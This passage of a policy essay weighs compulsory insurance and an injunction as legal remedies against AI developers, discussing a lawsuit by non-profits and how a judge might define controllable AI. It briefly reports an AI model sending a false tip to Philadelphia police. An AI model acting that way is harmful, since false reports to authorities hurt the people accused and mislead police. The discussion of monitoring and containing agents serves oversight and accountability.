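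Compulsory insurance would give insurers a reason to inspect developers. American nuclear operators must buy about $500 million of cover for each site and contribute to a shared fund, which together provide roughly $16 billion. That is 0.1% of Cutler and Summers's estimate of Covid's cost. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites a warning in Anthropic's share-sale documents that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If so, a law requiring full cover would amount to a ban. Partial cover would still be useful for ordinary accidents, where insurers could charge careless developers more if they were allowed to see records like the 80 incidents.

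An injunction is the most direct remedy because a judge can grant one before the worst harm happens. Platkin LLP represents four non-profits, including Irreplaceable and Public Citizen, that want an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They cite the companies' own forecasts of disaster and recent incidents, such as a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police. Private plaintiffs under this law must first show that they lost money or property, though California's highest court has let an organisation count staff time spent responding to a threat as such a loss.

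The non-profits' harder task is to tell the judge what to forbid. California could ask for an order that OpenAI monitor every hacking test and keep the agents off the internet, and an inspector could check whether the company had obeyed. But an order to stop building AI that nobody can control would need a definition of control and a test for it, and the judge would have less technical help than Congress when writing them.
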